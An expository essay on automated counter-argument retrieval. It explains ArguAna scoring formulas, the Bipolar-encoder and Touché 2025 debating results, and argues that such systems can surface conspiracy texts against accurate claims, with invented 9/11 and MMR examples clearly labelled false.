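# Automated counter-argument retrieval: finding rebuttals to disinformation and to accurate claims

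## What counter-argument retrieval is and how it can be misused

Counter-argument retrieval is the computer science task of finding and ranking the existing texts that best rebut a given argument. Researchers build such systems to help people prepare for debates, to show readers the other side of an issue, and to answer disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread on purpose. A closely related system is args.me, a public search engine for arguments. Open Web Index's *Creating an index for searching arguments for controversial topics* describes how such engines show arguments for and against a claim side by side, on questions like school uniforms or the death penalty.

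A counter-argument retrieval system looks for a rebuttal to any claim, true or false. Suppose a user enters the claim that burning jet fuel cannot melt steel, so the fires cannot have brought down the World Trade Center towers in 2001. A good top result would be the fact-check by WWL-TV, a New Orleans television station. The station's sources explain that the steel did not have to melt for the towers to collapse. Steel can be soft at 538 °C, well below the temperature at which jet fuel burns. Thomas Eagar, a former MIT professor, told the station that steel has lost half its strength by about 590 to 650 °C.

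Now the user enters an accurate claim. NIST, the US standards agency that investigated the collapse, concluded that the planes cut support columns and knocked the fireproofing off the steel, and that fires of up to 1,000 °C then weakened the floors and columns until the floors sagged and pulled the outer columns inward. The system again searches for opposing texts. If its collection holds an essay arguing that conspirators blew up the towers with hidden explosives, that essay is an excellent match, because it discusses the same towers, fires and steel and disagrees with the claim. Both queries are invented examples, but texts of both kinds are easy to find online, and the second result requires no hacking.

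### Arguments and how to attack them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. Walton's *Argumentation Theory* (2009) also counts the inference, the step from premises to conclusion, as a part. A text's stance is whether it is for or against a claim.

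In a dialogue by Walton, Ann argues that governments should ban smoking because they should protect their citizens from harm and smoking is extremely harmful to the smoker's health. Modgil and Prakken's *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) names three ways to attack such an argument. An undermining attack disputes a premise, for example by denying that smoking does smokers much harm. A rebutting attack disputes the conclusion. Ann's partner Bob makes one when he replies that a ban would intrude on people's freedom of choice, which challenges neither of her premises. An undercutting attack disputes the inference from the premises to the conclusion. The jet-fuel fact-check is an example, because even if the fires never melted the steel, they could still have brought down the towers, since softened steel fails too.

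All three forms work just as well with false claims. For example, denying that smoking is harmful is a well-formed undermining attack, even though the denial is false. Modgil and Prakken's formal system offers some protection because it allows attacks only on the fallible parts of an argument, but someone must mark those parts in advance, and ordinary prose doesn't mark them.

Walton also distinguishes an attack on an argument from a refutation, which is an attack that defeats its target. In much of the theory, a bad attack is countered with another attack. On one criterion that Walton describes, a person should accept an argument only if each attack on it is answered by an acceptable argument. Retrieval usually stops after the system returns an attack on the argument the user submitted, so nobody supplies the reply that would expose a bad attack.

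### How the search works

A retrieval system searches a collection of texts called a corpus, such as a debate website, a newspaper archive or a large part of the web. It can return only what is in the corpus, so whoever assembles the corpus affects the quality of the results, even if they don't screen the texts. The text the user submits is called the query.

An embedding model then turns the query and every text in the corpus into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text means. Engineers compute the corpus embeddings ahead of time, which makes the first search fast. The system compares the query's embedding q with each document's embedding d, commonly by cosine similarity:

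sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' lengths as vectors, so a score of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difficulty. In this example, the first number is how much a text is about smoking bans, and the second is its side, positive for and negative against. A text in favour might be (10, 1) and a text against (10, −1). Their similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, so two texts that contradict each other score as nearly identical.

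In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave three embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments supporting or attacking it. With the best of the three, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training on matched pairs of right-side and wrong-side arguments cut that figure to 2%. On another set of test arguments, however, the training raised from 5.6% to 12.9% the share of results that took the requested side but belonged to a different claim.

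Most systems add a second stage, reranking, in which a slower model reads the query together with each text on the short list from the first search and reorders the list. Sparacino and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf reranker barely helped the untrained model, lowering its share of wrong-side results from 39.7% to 38.5%, and made the trained model much worse, raising its share from 2% to 35.3%.

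Opposing texts are hard to retrieve, so engineers have to train systems to find them. Sparacino and colleagues sort every text into one of four categories by whether it matches the claim's topic and whether it takes the requested side, but not by whether it is true. A careful rebuttal and a fabricated one therefore fall into the same category, and better training on this scheme should make a system better at rebutting both false and accurate claims.

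A text can also rank high without answering the query at all. *xPRT* (2026), a paper on training retrieval models, lists six debate arguments for which a standard embedding model's top result was on the subject but did not answer the point. For an argument about assisted suicide, the top result was the reply to a different argument from the debate. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues ran controlled tests on embedding-based search models, including the older Dragon+ and Contriever, and found that they favoured short documents, repeated names and literal word matches. When several of these biases were combined, the models chose the document containing the answer over a decoy without it less than 10% of the time.

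Many current systems add a last step, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from the retrieved texts, so the reader sees fluent prose instead of a list of links. Engineers often check such answers for faithfulness, meaning whether they follow from the retrieved texts. A faithful summary of an essay written only to attack a claim would pass this check. Fayyaz and colleagues found that giving a language model the documents their biased retrievers preferred could lower its performance by 34% compared with giving it no documents.

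### A warning without a test

*Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge* (Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein, 2018) defines the best counter-argument as one that addresses the same aspects as the original argument and takes the opposite stance. Shi, Cao and Nguyen (2023), of Nanjing University, built a model on this definition in *Revisiting the Role of Similarity and Dissimilarity in Best Counter Argument Retrieval*. In the ethics statement at the end of the paper, they write that such a system can serve "both beneficial and malicious ends". It can help fight fake news, but it can also find "fake news or conspiracy theories which counters legitimate arguments". They conclude that further work should "integrate trustworthy qualities into counter-argument retrieval".

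They do not specify those qualities, which could include a publisher's reputation, the evidence a text cites or its agreement with expert opinion. Each would produce a different ranking. For example, an unknown blogger with excellent sources would rank high on evidence but low on reputation.

Shi and colleagues also did not test this by giving their model accurate claims and counting the conspiracy theories it retrieved. Their experiments measure only how often the one counter-argument marked as correct ranks first, and they say in their limitations section that they have not yet considered argument quality, such as logic or persuasiveness. Their warning is plausible, and they knew their system well, but they give no estimate of how often the harm occurs.

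*Towards a New Science of Disinformation* (2022) describes how argument generators such as IBM's Debater search a corpus for claims and evidence, select the strongest, arrange them by theme and then repeat the process to rebut an opponent's reply. The paper says that arguing with a user who has believed fake media will require the same general process. Arguing in favour of the fake story would require it too. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), which concerns automated replies to political claims, acknowledges that a similar setup could optimise harmful messaging. The researchers withheld their refined prompts and their full list of rhetorical techniques for that reason. They also did not verify the factual content of the individual replies.

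### Deliberate misuse and accidental harm

This problem is usually called dual use, a term people use in two incompatible ways. Some apply it to any unintended consequence of research. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) proposes a narrower definition for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It defines dual use as the "malicious reuse" of research products, such as code, data or models, whose makers intended no harm. It explicitly excludes secondary harms that nobody intended.

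This definition of dual use covers a propagandist who submits NIST's findings to collect material against them, but not a curious reader who submits the same findings to hear the other side and comes away believing in hidden explosives. The system does the same thing for both. Screening out malicious users would not protect the curious reader, and I suspect there are many more such readers than propagandists.

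The ethics checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, applies to both readers. As reproduced in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026), it lists three kinds of harm for authors to consider: harm from misuse, harm from incorrect results, and harm from a system that works as intended. The curious reader's case is the third kind, because the demolition essay is a correct result by the standard of same topic and opposite stance.

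Kaffee and colleagues also surveyed people in the field in 2022. Of the 48 who completed the questionnaire, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, 46% said they thought about it often or always, and about a third took no steps to prevent misuse. Respondents rated information retrieval and text mining the least vulnerable of eleven research areas, at 2.7 out of 5, and surveillance was the only harm listed for it. The sample is small and probably over-represents people who care about the subject. Still, manipulation was listed for five of the other areas but not for the one that covers search systems. The checklist that came out of the survey does include a question for every researcher about whether their work could help someone spread disinformation.

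### What counts as a legitimate argument

Shi and colleagues worry about attacks on "legitimate arguments", a phrase that could mean at least three things.

If the argument is accurate, like NIST's account of the collapse, most texts that oppose it outright will be wrong, and a system would do better to return a correction of some detail, a clearly labelled falsehood or nothing. An old argument against such caution, from John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill, is that dissenters keep the rest of us alert even when their views are false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records the opposite worry, that seductive bad arguments can make people's beliefs less accurate. People turn to search engines for topics they know little about, and the encyclopedia notes that most people are poor at spotting fallacies on such topics.

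The argument may also be reasonable but disputed. Ann's case for a smoking ban rests partly on facts about health and partly on a view of what governments are for, and no fact-check can settle the second part. Readers of such an argument need to see the strongest opposing one, and a filter that removed it would do harm.

The hardest kind of argument is one that is merely mainstream, meaning that most people accept it or official bodies endorse it. Endorsement is often a good guide to accuracy, but not always. The ethics statement of *Missci* (2024), a dataset of misrepresented science, acknowledges that its evaluation may favour models that agree with the best knowledge available during COVID-19, and that such knowledge may change. *I Am Not a Conspiracy Theorist* (Baden, Springer and colleagues, 2026) identifies the rejection of institutional validation as a key mark of people who support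 conspiracy theories. A filter based on official approval would therefore block many conspiracy theories, but it would also block correct scientific claims that are not yet accepted and the occasional conspiracy claim that turns out to be true. For mainstream arguments, a system has to let counter-evidence through and judge it as evidence.

### Where truth enters, and who decides

How a system handles an accurate claim depends on the stage at which truth is taken into account and on who decides what is true.

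A counter-argument retrieval system can include safeguards for accuracy at several points. A curator can keep unreliable texts out of the corpus. An engineer can add a credibility signal, such as a rating of the source, to the ranking formula. A language model can check the retrieved texts before it writes, or the system can add a warning label to the output. If a system has none of these safeguards, readers have to judge accuracy themselves.

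The second question is partly about power. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people with more power can typically impose their own standards of good argument on everyone else. A truth filter can also be abused. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) describes two ways this could happen. Outsiders may word their claims to exploit a fact-checking system's weaknesses, so that it discredits something correct. Malicious actors may also run their own fact-checking system, with hidden triggers that let them choose the verdict.

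## The ArguAna benchmark: scoring the best counter-argument

ArguAna is a collection of debate arguments and their rebuttals that researchers use to test counter-argument retrieval. Wachsmuth and colleagues released it in 2018 with their definition of the best counter-argument, and developers of embedding models still report scores on it. Engineers train their systems to find the kind of answer that a benchmark counts as right. In ArguAna, the right answer is the rebuttal that contributors to one debate website placed next to an argument.

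### Where the arguments come from

Each debate on the website, idebate.org, has a motion as its title, such as "This House would limit the right to bear arms", and contains an introduction, points for and against the motion, and a bibliography. A point is a one-sentence conclusion followed by a few sentences of premises. Nearly every point has a counter, a shorter text that argues against it. In the gun debate, one point is that owning a gun is part of the right to self-defence, because law-abiding people should be able to protect their families at home. The counter is that burglars do not deserve to die for stealing, and that armed homeowners may lead more criminals to carry weapons.

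Wachsmuth and colleagues downloaded the site in January 2018 and collected 1,069 debates on 15 themes, with 6,779 points, 6,753 of which had a counter. They assumed that the site's own counter is the best one available, because the contributors try to present both sides of each topic in a balanced way. This assumption gives thousands of right answers without hand labelling, but if another text in the collection is a better rebuttal, a system that ranks it first gets no credit.

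The collection does not label points or counters as true or false. The bibliographies could have given a rough indication of credibility, but the experiments used only the points and counters.

### Eight versions of the task

The benchmark is based on the 2018 definition of the best counter-argument as one that addresses the same aspects as the original argument but takes the opposite stance. Wachsmuth and colleagues tested this hypothesis with eight retrieval tasks. In each, the system receives an argument and must rank its true counter above a set of wrong candidates. The tasks differ in where the wrong candidates come from and in whether they include points, counters or both. The researchers kept every debate whole when they divided the collection into training, validation and test sets, so that systems are not tested on topics from their training data.

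The table gives the best test-set result for each task. Accuracy at rank one is the share of arguments for which the true counter-argument ranked first.

| Source of candidates | Candidates | Wrong candidates per argument | Best accuracy at rank one | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same debate | Opposing counters | 2.9 | 74.5% | 25.7% |
| Same debate | All counters | 6.6 | 57.7% | 13.1% |
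| Same debate | Opposing points and counters | 6.6 | 60.3% | 13.1% |
| Same debate | All points and counters | 13.3 | 44.9% | 7.0% |
| Same theme | All counters | 136 | 54.2% | 0.7% |
| Same theme | All points and counters | 271 | 41.0% | 0.4% |
| Whole test set | All counters | 1,400 | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Whole test set | All points and counters | 2,800 | 32.4% | 0.0% |

Wachsmuth and colleagues emphasise two of these results. When the system chose from about 7.6 opposing candidates from the same debate, including the true counter, it ranked the true counter first 60.3% of the time. When it chose from the whole test set, it did so 32.4% of the time, and the true counter's average rank was 15.

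The system can easily discard texts on other subjects, but it has much more trouble ruling out texts on the same subject that take the argument's own side. Within a single debate, adding those same-side texts to the opposing ones cut accuracy from 60.3% to 44.9%, although it only doubled the number of wrong candidates. Expanding the search to the whole test set multiplied the wrong candidates by about 200 but lowered accuracy by only another 12.5 points.

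### The 2018 scoring formula

Later researchers call the 2018 method Simple-SD, for similarity and dissimilarity. It compares each candidate with two parts of the original argument, the conclusion and the premises, because a rebuttal may attack either. It makes each comparison in two ways:

- Word similarity, w, compares how often each word stem occurs in the two texts. The method adds up the differences and inverts the total, so a small difference gives a high similarity.
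- Embedding similarity, e, represents each word as an embedding and works out the shortest total distance over which the words of one text would have to move to match the words of the other. It then inverts that distance.

This produces four numbers for each candidate: w_con and e_con for its similarity to the conclusion, and w_pre and e_pre for its similarity to the premises. The method combines the two word similarities in one of four ways:

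w↓ = the smaller of w_con and w_pre
w↑ = the larger of w_con and w_pre
w× = w_con × w_pre
w+ = w_con + w_pre

It combines the embedding similarities in the same four ways, giving e↓, e↑, e× and e+. The score of a candidate is then

score = α · sim − (1 − α) · dissim

Here sim and dissim are two different choices from w↓ + e↓, w↑ + e↑, w× + e× and w+ + e+. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each term counts. The candidate with the highest score ranks first. Subtracting dissim is meant to favour candidates that differ from the argument in some respect, as a proxy for opposite stance.

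Wachsmuth and colleagues tried α values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The 60.3% result came from the version with α = 1.0 and sim = w× + e×, which subtracts nothing. In that task they had already removed every candidate on the argument's own side, so the formula only had to match subject matter.

The 32.4% result came from this version:

score = 0.9 · (w+ + e+) − 0.1 · (w↑ + e↑)

The researchers describe it as giving credit for high overall similarity while penalising too much similarity to either part. A little algebra makes its behaviour clearer. The sum of two numbers is the larger plus the smaller, so w+ = w↑ + w↓ and e+ = e↑ + e↓. Substituting these gives

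score = 0.8 · (w↑ + e↑) + 0.9 · (w↓ + e↓)

Because both weights are positive, a candidate's score always rises as it becomes more similar to the argument. The score rises slightly more when the added similarity is to the part of the argument that the candidate resembles less. The formula doesn't detect disagreement, so a close paraphrase of the original argument could outscore any rebuttal.

The subtraction does help a little. The paper's *Supplementary Material* gives validation results for many settings. On the task where all points and counters come from the same theme, accuracy was 45.7% with the subtraction and 43.5% for the same formula without it. But a two-point gain from a small change in weights is weak evidence that the method models opposite stance.

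Wachsmuth and colleagues had looked for a more direct measure of stance. They tested whether arguments and their counters differ in sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is) and found a correlation close to zero. They also tested whether counters use different vocabulary and found that the true counter tends to share more words with the argument than other candidates do. The site's counters are easy to recognise because each was written in reply to a particular point, and a good reply repeats that point's terms. The experiments support the "same aspects" half of the hypothesis well but provide much less evidence about the "opposite stance" half.

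### The Bipolar-encoder

To improve on hand-picked weights, Shi and colleagues used a standard machine-learning method to learn how to combine 20 similarity measures, but accuracy on the whole test set rose only to 33.7%. Their own model, the Bipolar-encoder, did much better. It is built on BERT, a 2018 language model that turns text into embeddings, and works in four steps.

1. **Shared encoder.** One copy of BERT turns the argument into an embedding u and each candidate into an embedding v.
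2. **Retrieval head.** A layer of learned weights transforms u and v, and the model takes the dot product of the results, which is the top of the cosine-similarity fraction. The candidates with the highest products form a shortlist.
3. **Classification head.** For each candidate on the shortlist, the model joins three lists of numbers end to end: u, v and |u − v|. The last is the absolute difference between the embeddings, position by position. A normalising step and another layer of weights turn the joined list into ŷ, the estimated probability that the candidate is the true counter.
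4. **Reranking.** The model sorts the shortlist by ŷ.

The smoking-ban example shows how |u − v| can help. Cosine similarity barely separated the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), but their absolute difference is (0, 2), which means they match on topic and differ clearly on side. A classifier can learn to look for that pattern. Real embeddings do not reserve one position for topic and another for side, but training can find combinations of positions that work similarly.

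Shi and colleagues trained both heads together on triples, each made of an argument p, its true counter c⁺ and a randomly chosen wrong candidate c⁻. The total loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = max(d(p, c⁺) − d(p, c⁻) + m, 0) + CE(p, c⁺) + CE(p, c⁻)

The first term is the triplet loss, which trains the retrieval head. Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin, which the researchers set to 1. The term is zero when the true counter is at least m closer to the argument than the wrong candidate is. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which trains the classification head. It equals −log ŷ for the true counter and −log(1 − ŷ) for the wrong candidate, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

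With a shortlist of ten drawn from the whole test set, the Bipolar-encoder ranked the true counter-argument first 48.86% of the time. A version with only the retrieval head did so 30.04% of the time. Shi and colleagues write that training the two heads separately works slightly better on longer shortlists, but their results table shows higher scores for joint training at every length, including 48.89% versus 41.74% with 50 candidates.

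When they removed |u − v|, accuracy fell to 13.40%, which they take as confirmation that dissimilarity is essential to the task. A simpler explanation is that, without |u − v|, the last layer multiplies u and v by separate sets of weights and adds the results. For a given argument, u is the same for every candidate, so it can affect their order only slightly, through the rescaling in the normalising step. The head therefore ranks candidates almost entirely by their own features, regardless of the argument they are meant to answer. Randomly shuffling a shortlist of ten would put the right text first at most 10% of the time on average, and 13.40% is not far above that. With a shortlist of 50, the reduced model scored 1.24%, below the 2% ceiling for shuffling.

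The experiment therefore shows that the classifier needs some way to compare the two texts. The researchers report no version that replaces dissimilarity with another comparison, such as the product of u and v, so it is unclear whether the classifier needs dissimilarity in particular.

The model is also tiny by current standards, with about 110 million parameters. Training took about 60 hours on one graphics card, so someone who wanted a rebuttal engine for propaganda could afford it.

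### An accurate claim and its highest-scoring rebuttal

For example, the conclusion of one accurate argument is that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism. Its premise is that large studies found no higher rate of autism in vaccinated children than in unvaccinated children.

Suppose the corpus holds three candidates. The supporting text says that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism and that the journal that published the 1998 study behind the scare has retracted it. The conspiratorial text says that the vaccine causes autism and that health officials rigged the studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children. The off-topic text argues for banning cars from city centres.

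The similarities below are invented. To keep the table short, each one is the sum of the word similarity and the embedding similarity, assuming the candidate is closer to the same part of the argument on both measures. The scores use the 2018 formula with 0.9 and 0.1.

| Candidate | Similarity to conclusion | Similarity to premise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 × 1.9 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.59 |
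| Conspiratorial | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 × 2.3 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.95 |
| Off-topic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.42 |

The conspiratorial text scores higher than the supporting text because it contradicts the argument's conclusion in nearly the same words and attacks the studies that the premise relies on. The supporting text agrees with the conclusion but uses different evidence, so it matches the premise less well.

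If the query is reversed, a user submits the conspiratorial text, and the corpus holds the accurate argument, a second text that supports the conspiracy with a different story, and the essay about cars. With the same invented similarities, the accurate argument scores 1.95, the second conspiratorial text 1.59 and the essay 0.42. The system therefore retrieves a good rebuttal of a false claim using the same arithmetic.

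If the supporting text had also discussed the comparison studies, with a similarity of 1.2 to both parts, it would have scored 2.04 and beaten the conspiratorial text. The 2018 formula can make this error, ranking a text that supports the argument above one that opposes it. The Bipolar-encoder is designed to correct such errors, and correcting this one would return the conspiratorial text to first place.

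Both models take only the wording of the query and the candidates as input, not their truth. Whether a user gets a fact-check or a conspiracy theory therefore depends on which claim they submit and what the corpus contains. The training labels do not indicate truth either, because they record only which counter the website placed beside which point.

### A debate site and the open web

The example is probably unfair as far as idebate.org is concerned, since a curated debate site is unlikely to hold many texts claiming that officials rigged vaccine studies. The debates that Wachsmuth and colleagues mention concern gun control, boxing and blasphemy laws, where informed people disagree about what governments should do. Only 57 of the 1,069 debates fall under health and 41 under science. The researchers describe the points as mostly detailed and well written. A student who uses such a system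 to prepare for a debate on boxing will, and should, find reasonable opposing arguments.

The reply has limits even there, because policy arguments contain factual claims that the experiments do not check. One example that Shi and colleagues take from the corpus pairs the point that a public smoking ban would be hard to enforce with a counter citing reports that about 99% of premises in Scotland were complying three months after the ban there began. The rebuttal rests mostly on that figure, but a made-up one would have received practically the same score. The site's format also calls for a counter whether or not a point deserves one, and 99.6% of the points collected have one.

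More importantly, the reply is a defense of the corpus, not the model. Any protection comes from the curators of idebate.org, and it disappears when someone runs the model on another collection. Wachsmuth and colleagues present their method as working for any argument, given a pool of candidates, and intended it for argument search engines and automatic debating systems. Shi and colleagues also want to search collections of thousands or millions of arguments, and they mention scientific journals and legal documents.

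Almost every point on idebate.org has a counter that someone wrote for it, but when the same model searches the open web, an accurate claim may have no sound rebuttal at all. Wachsmuth and colleagues acknowledge that "not always a real counterargument exists", and they suggest returning a text with similar aspects and the opposite stance anyway. That is sensible for a debate about boxing, but for the claim that MMR does not cause autism, it means returning the best-matching denial.

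Opposing texts also come from different kinds of people. Scientists who accept a well-established finding have little reason to write a point-by-point attack on it. Most people who do write one reject the finding, and they tend to engage closely with its details, as the conspiratorial text in the example does. False pages are therefore probably common among web pages that oppose an established fact outright, and some of them will match the query very well. A propagandist who understood the scoring could make the match even closer by copying the claim's wording.

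Other changes make the model less effective, and so less harmful. Web pages are not divided into points and counters, and Shi and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that someone has already picked out the arguments. A larger pool also lowers accuracy. A fact-check of the autism theory repeats the theory's terms while agreeing with the accurate claim, so a model that detects stance poorly might return the fact-check by mistake. The 2018 formula could therefore be safer on the web than a better model, because it is less accurate at finding counter-arguments.

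These are reasons to expect a problem, but neither paper ran its model on web pages, so the size of the risk on the open web is unknown.

### ArguAna in today's embedding benchmarks

ArguAna is also one of the 18 datasets in *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), which tests how well search models handle material they were not trained on. The BEIR version has 1,406 queries, a corpus of 8,674 texts and one right answer for each query. Its queries average 193 words because each is a whole argument, whereas queries in the other datasets are a sentence or a few keywords.

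The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a larger suite, then added ArguAna. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) lists it among the ten retrieval tasks in the suite's second English version. MTEB's task catalogue, the *Retrieval* page, also includes Persian, Dutch, Polish and Vietnamese versions, and a 100-query variant where the task is to find the counter-argument that directly refutes the query.

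BEIR and MTEB do not score the task by accuracy at rank one. They use nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It gives credit for each relevant result, reduces the credit for results further down the list, and divides the total by the best total possible. ArguAna has one right answer per query, so the calculation becomes very simple. If the right answer is at rank r, the query scores

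nDCG@10 = 1 / log₂(r + 1) when r is 10 or less, and 0 otherwise

A correct answer ranked first scores 1, second 0.63, third 0.5 and tenth 0.29. The benchmark score is the average over all queries, which developers usually multiply by 100.

A model that always ranked the correct counter-argument second would score 0% on accuracy at rank one and 63 on nDCG@10. The Bipolar-encoder's 48.86% accuracy therefore can't be compared directly with a modern model's nDCG@10 in the eighties. The collections also differ in size, with 2,801 candidates in the 2018 setup and 8,674 texts in BEIR.

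The best ArguAna score in the original benchmark paper, *MTEB* (2022), was about 54. Developers have since reported much higher scores. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) reports 88.18 for the model of that name and 82.76 for the best of the five rivals it lists. *Gemini Embedding* (2025) reports 86.44 for Google's model. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Gemini Embedding 2* that its successor scores slightly lower on ArguAna, at 83.60, but higher on average across all the multilingual MTEB tasks. Small models still score much lower. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) report in *EmbeddingGemma 2* a score of 59.95 for a Google model that uses 271 million parameters for text.

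Such a score can be roughly converted to the older measure. A query scores 1 if its true counter comes first and at most 0.63 otherwise, so an average of 0.88 means that between 68% and 88% of the true counters come first. Even 68% is well above the Bipolar-encoder's 48.86%, and it was achieved on a larger collection, so the best embedding models are very probably better than the Bipolar-encoder at finding the site's counters.

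Some of the progress may come from familiarity with the test. The original corpus includes 4,065 training pairs from the same website, and developers are free to train on them. In their comparisons, Schechter Vera and colleagues excluded any model trained on more than a quarter of the evaluation data, because they think such overlap undermines the results. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 69.39 on altered versions of the test texts, down from 75.26 on the originals. This moderate fall suggests some reliance on exact wording but not memorisation alone.

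Qwen3-Embedding-8B is also the best of the three models that Sparacino and colleagues tested, but before further training it often returned texts on the wrong side. Deleting the stance word, such as "attacking", from the instruction changed the similarity between the query and the wrong-side texts by only 0.036 on average. ArguAna and this test use different texts, but together the results suggest that a model can do well on ArguAna while making little use of stance. The true counter answers one particular point, so it is usually among the texts closest to that point, and a model can find it by topic alone.

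A high ArguAna score is therefore weak evidence of what a model would retrieve from the open web when given an accurate claim. The model might return a conspiratorial text or an article that supports the claim. This uncertainty matters because these are general-purpose models. Shanbhogue and colleagues recommend theirs for search and retrieval-augmented generation, so it may select the texts used to answer a health question even though nobody set out to build a counter-argument system.

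ArguAna would not reveal whether a model tends to retrieve dangerous texts. It treats each text as either the right answer or a wrong one, and gives no credit for a wrong answer, whether harmless or dangerous. A model would lose as much credit for ranking a fabricated vaccine scare first as for ranking an essay about cars first. Some evaluations of health search do subtract credit for harmful pages.

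## Retrieval-augmented debating: a system scored on opposing its user

In retrieval-augmented debating, a language model argues against a person over several turns, using arguments it retrieves from a collection. The system has to find an existing rebuttal, which is all that ArguAna tests, and also put it into words and defend it when the person replies.

IBM's Project Debater (2021) is an early example of such a system. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a fully automatic system that searched for counter-arguments to challenge people in formal debates, where each side gives long speeches to win over an audience. *Out of the Echo Chamber* (Orbach and colleagues, 2020) focuses more on readers who rarely meet opposing views. In its task, systems are given a debate speech and must pick out the speeches from the other side that directly counter it.

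### The Touché 2025 task

Touché is a yearly series of competitions for software that works with arguments. In 2025 its organisers asked teams to build systems that argue against a simulated user. Two teams entered debating systems, with six from Georgia Tech and one from SINAI.

All the systems used the same collection of about 300,000 arguments, which the organisers took from about 1,500 debates in the ClaimRev dataset. Each entry lists one claim that the argument supports and one that it attacks. For example, the argument that pineapple on pizza insults the dish's Italian origins supports the claim "Pineapple does not belong on pizza" and attacks "Pineapple belongs on pizza". ClaimRev supplied only one of the two claims, so the organisers filled in the other automatically, sometimes by having a language model write a negation. A system can therefore look for counter-arguments by searching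 the attacked claims, whereas an ArguAna system has to infer opposition from the text. Entries also have a field for references, but they don't record whether the argument is accurate.

The debates began with claims from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The organisers chose 100 test claims and made sure the collection held enough arguments about them. In each debate, the simulated user states a claim, the system replies in at most 60 words, the user attacks the reply, and the exchange continues for up to five turns.

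The organisers scored each reply on four yes-or-no criteria, which they adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation:

- **Quantity:** The reply contains at least one argument that attacks the user's position or defends the system's own, and at most one of each type of attack and defence.
- **Quality:** The reply can be deduced from the retrieved arguments.
- **Relation:** The reply is coherent with the conversation and expresses a stance contrary to the user's.
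- **Manner:** The reply is clear and precise.

The task's web page, Touché's *Retrieval-Augmented Debating 2025* (2025), summarizes the Quality criterion as "be truthful", but the accompanying test is whether the response is faithful to the retrieved arguments. The Relation criterion requires the system to disagree with the user, whatever the user has claimed.

### Grounded replies and opposing replies

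The table gives the share of each system's replies that met each criterion. The score is the average of the four.

| System | Score | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Retrieval-only baseline | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| SINAI (Llama 3, 8B) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
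| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.17 |

The organisers' baseline finds the entry whose attacked claim best matches the words of the user's message and returns that entry's argument unchanged. It automatically gets a perfect Quality score, because any text can be deduced from itself. Its low Relation score probably comes from the word matching. "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" share almost every word, so the baseline can easily return an argument for the user's own side.

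By contrast, the language models usually opposed the user, but on average only 13% of their replies followed from the retrieved arguments. The Georgia Tech team instructed its six models to base their arguments strictly on the evidence provided, in a prompt that *DS@GT at Touché* (Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar, 2025) prints in full. GPT-4.1 did so in 17% of its replies.

Neither criterion measures truth, and a perfect Quality score shows only that a system added nothing of its own to the arguments it retrieved. If a user summarises NIST's account of how fire brought down the World Trade Center towers, and the system retrieves and repeats an argument that conspirators planted explosives, its reply passes both Quality and Relation. If another user makes the claim about jet fuel and melting steel, and the collection has nothing on how heat weakens steel, a model that supplies this fact from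 its training gives an accurate rebuttal but fails Quality.

Kiesel and colleagues report that experts judged a random sample of 20 debates. The organisers planned, they write, to use these judgments to choose the best automatic evaluator for each criterion and then apply it to all the debates. However, the published figures appear to come directly from the experts, because the column averages in the table match the experts' approval rates for the sampled replies to within rounding. Those rates were 57%, 24%, 78% and 52% on the four criteria.

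The automatic evaluators that the teams submitted were poor judges of Quality, which is whether a reply can be deduced from the retrieved arguments. When an evaluator accepted a reply, the experts agreed at most 20% of the time. Accepting every reply would have matched the experts 24% of the time.

### The flat-Earth exchange

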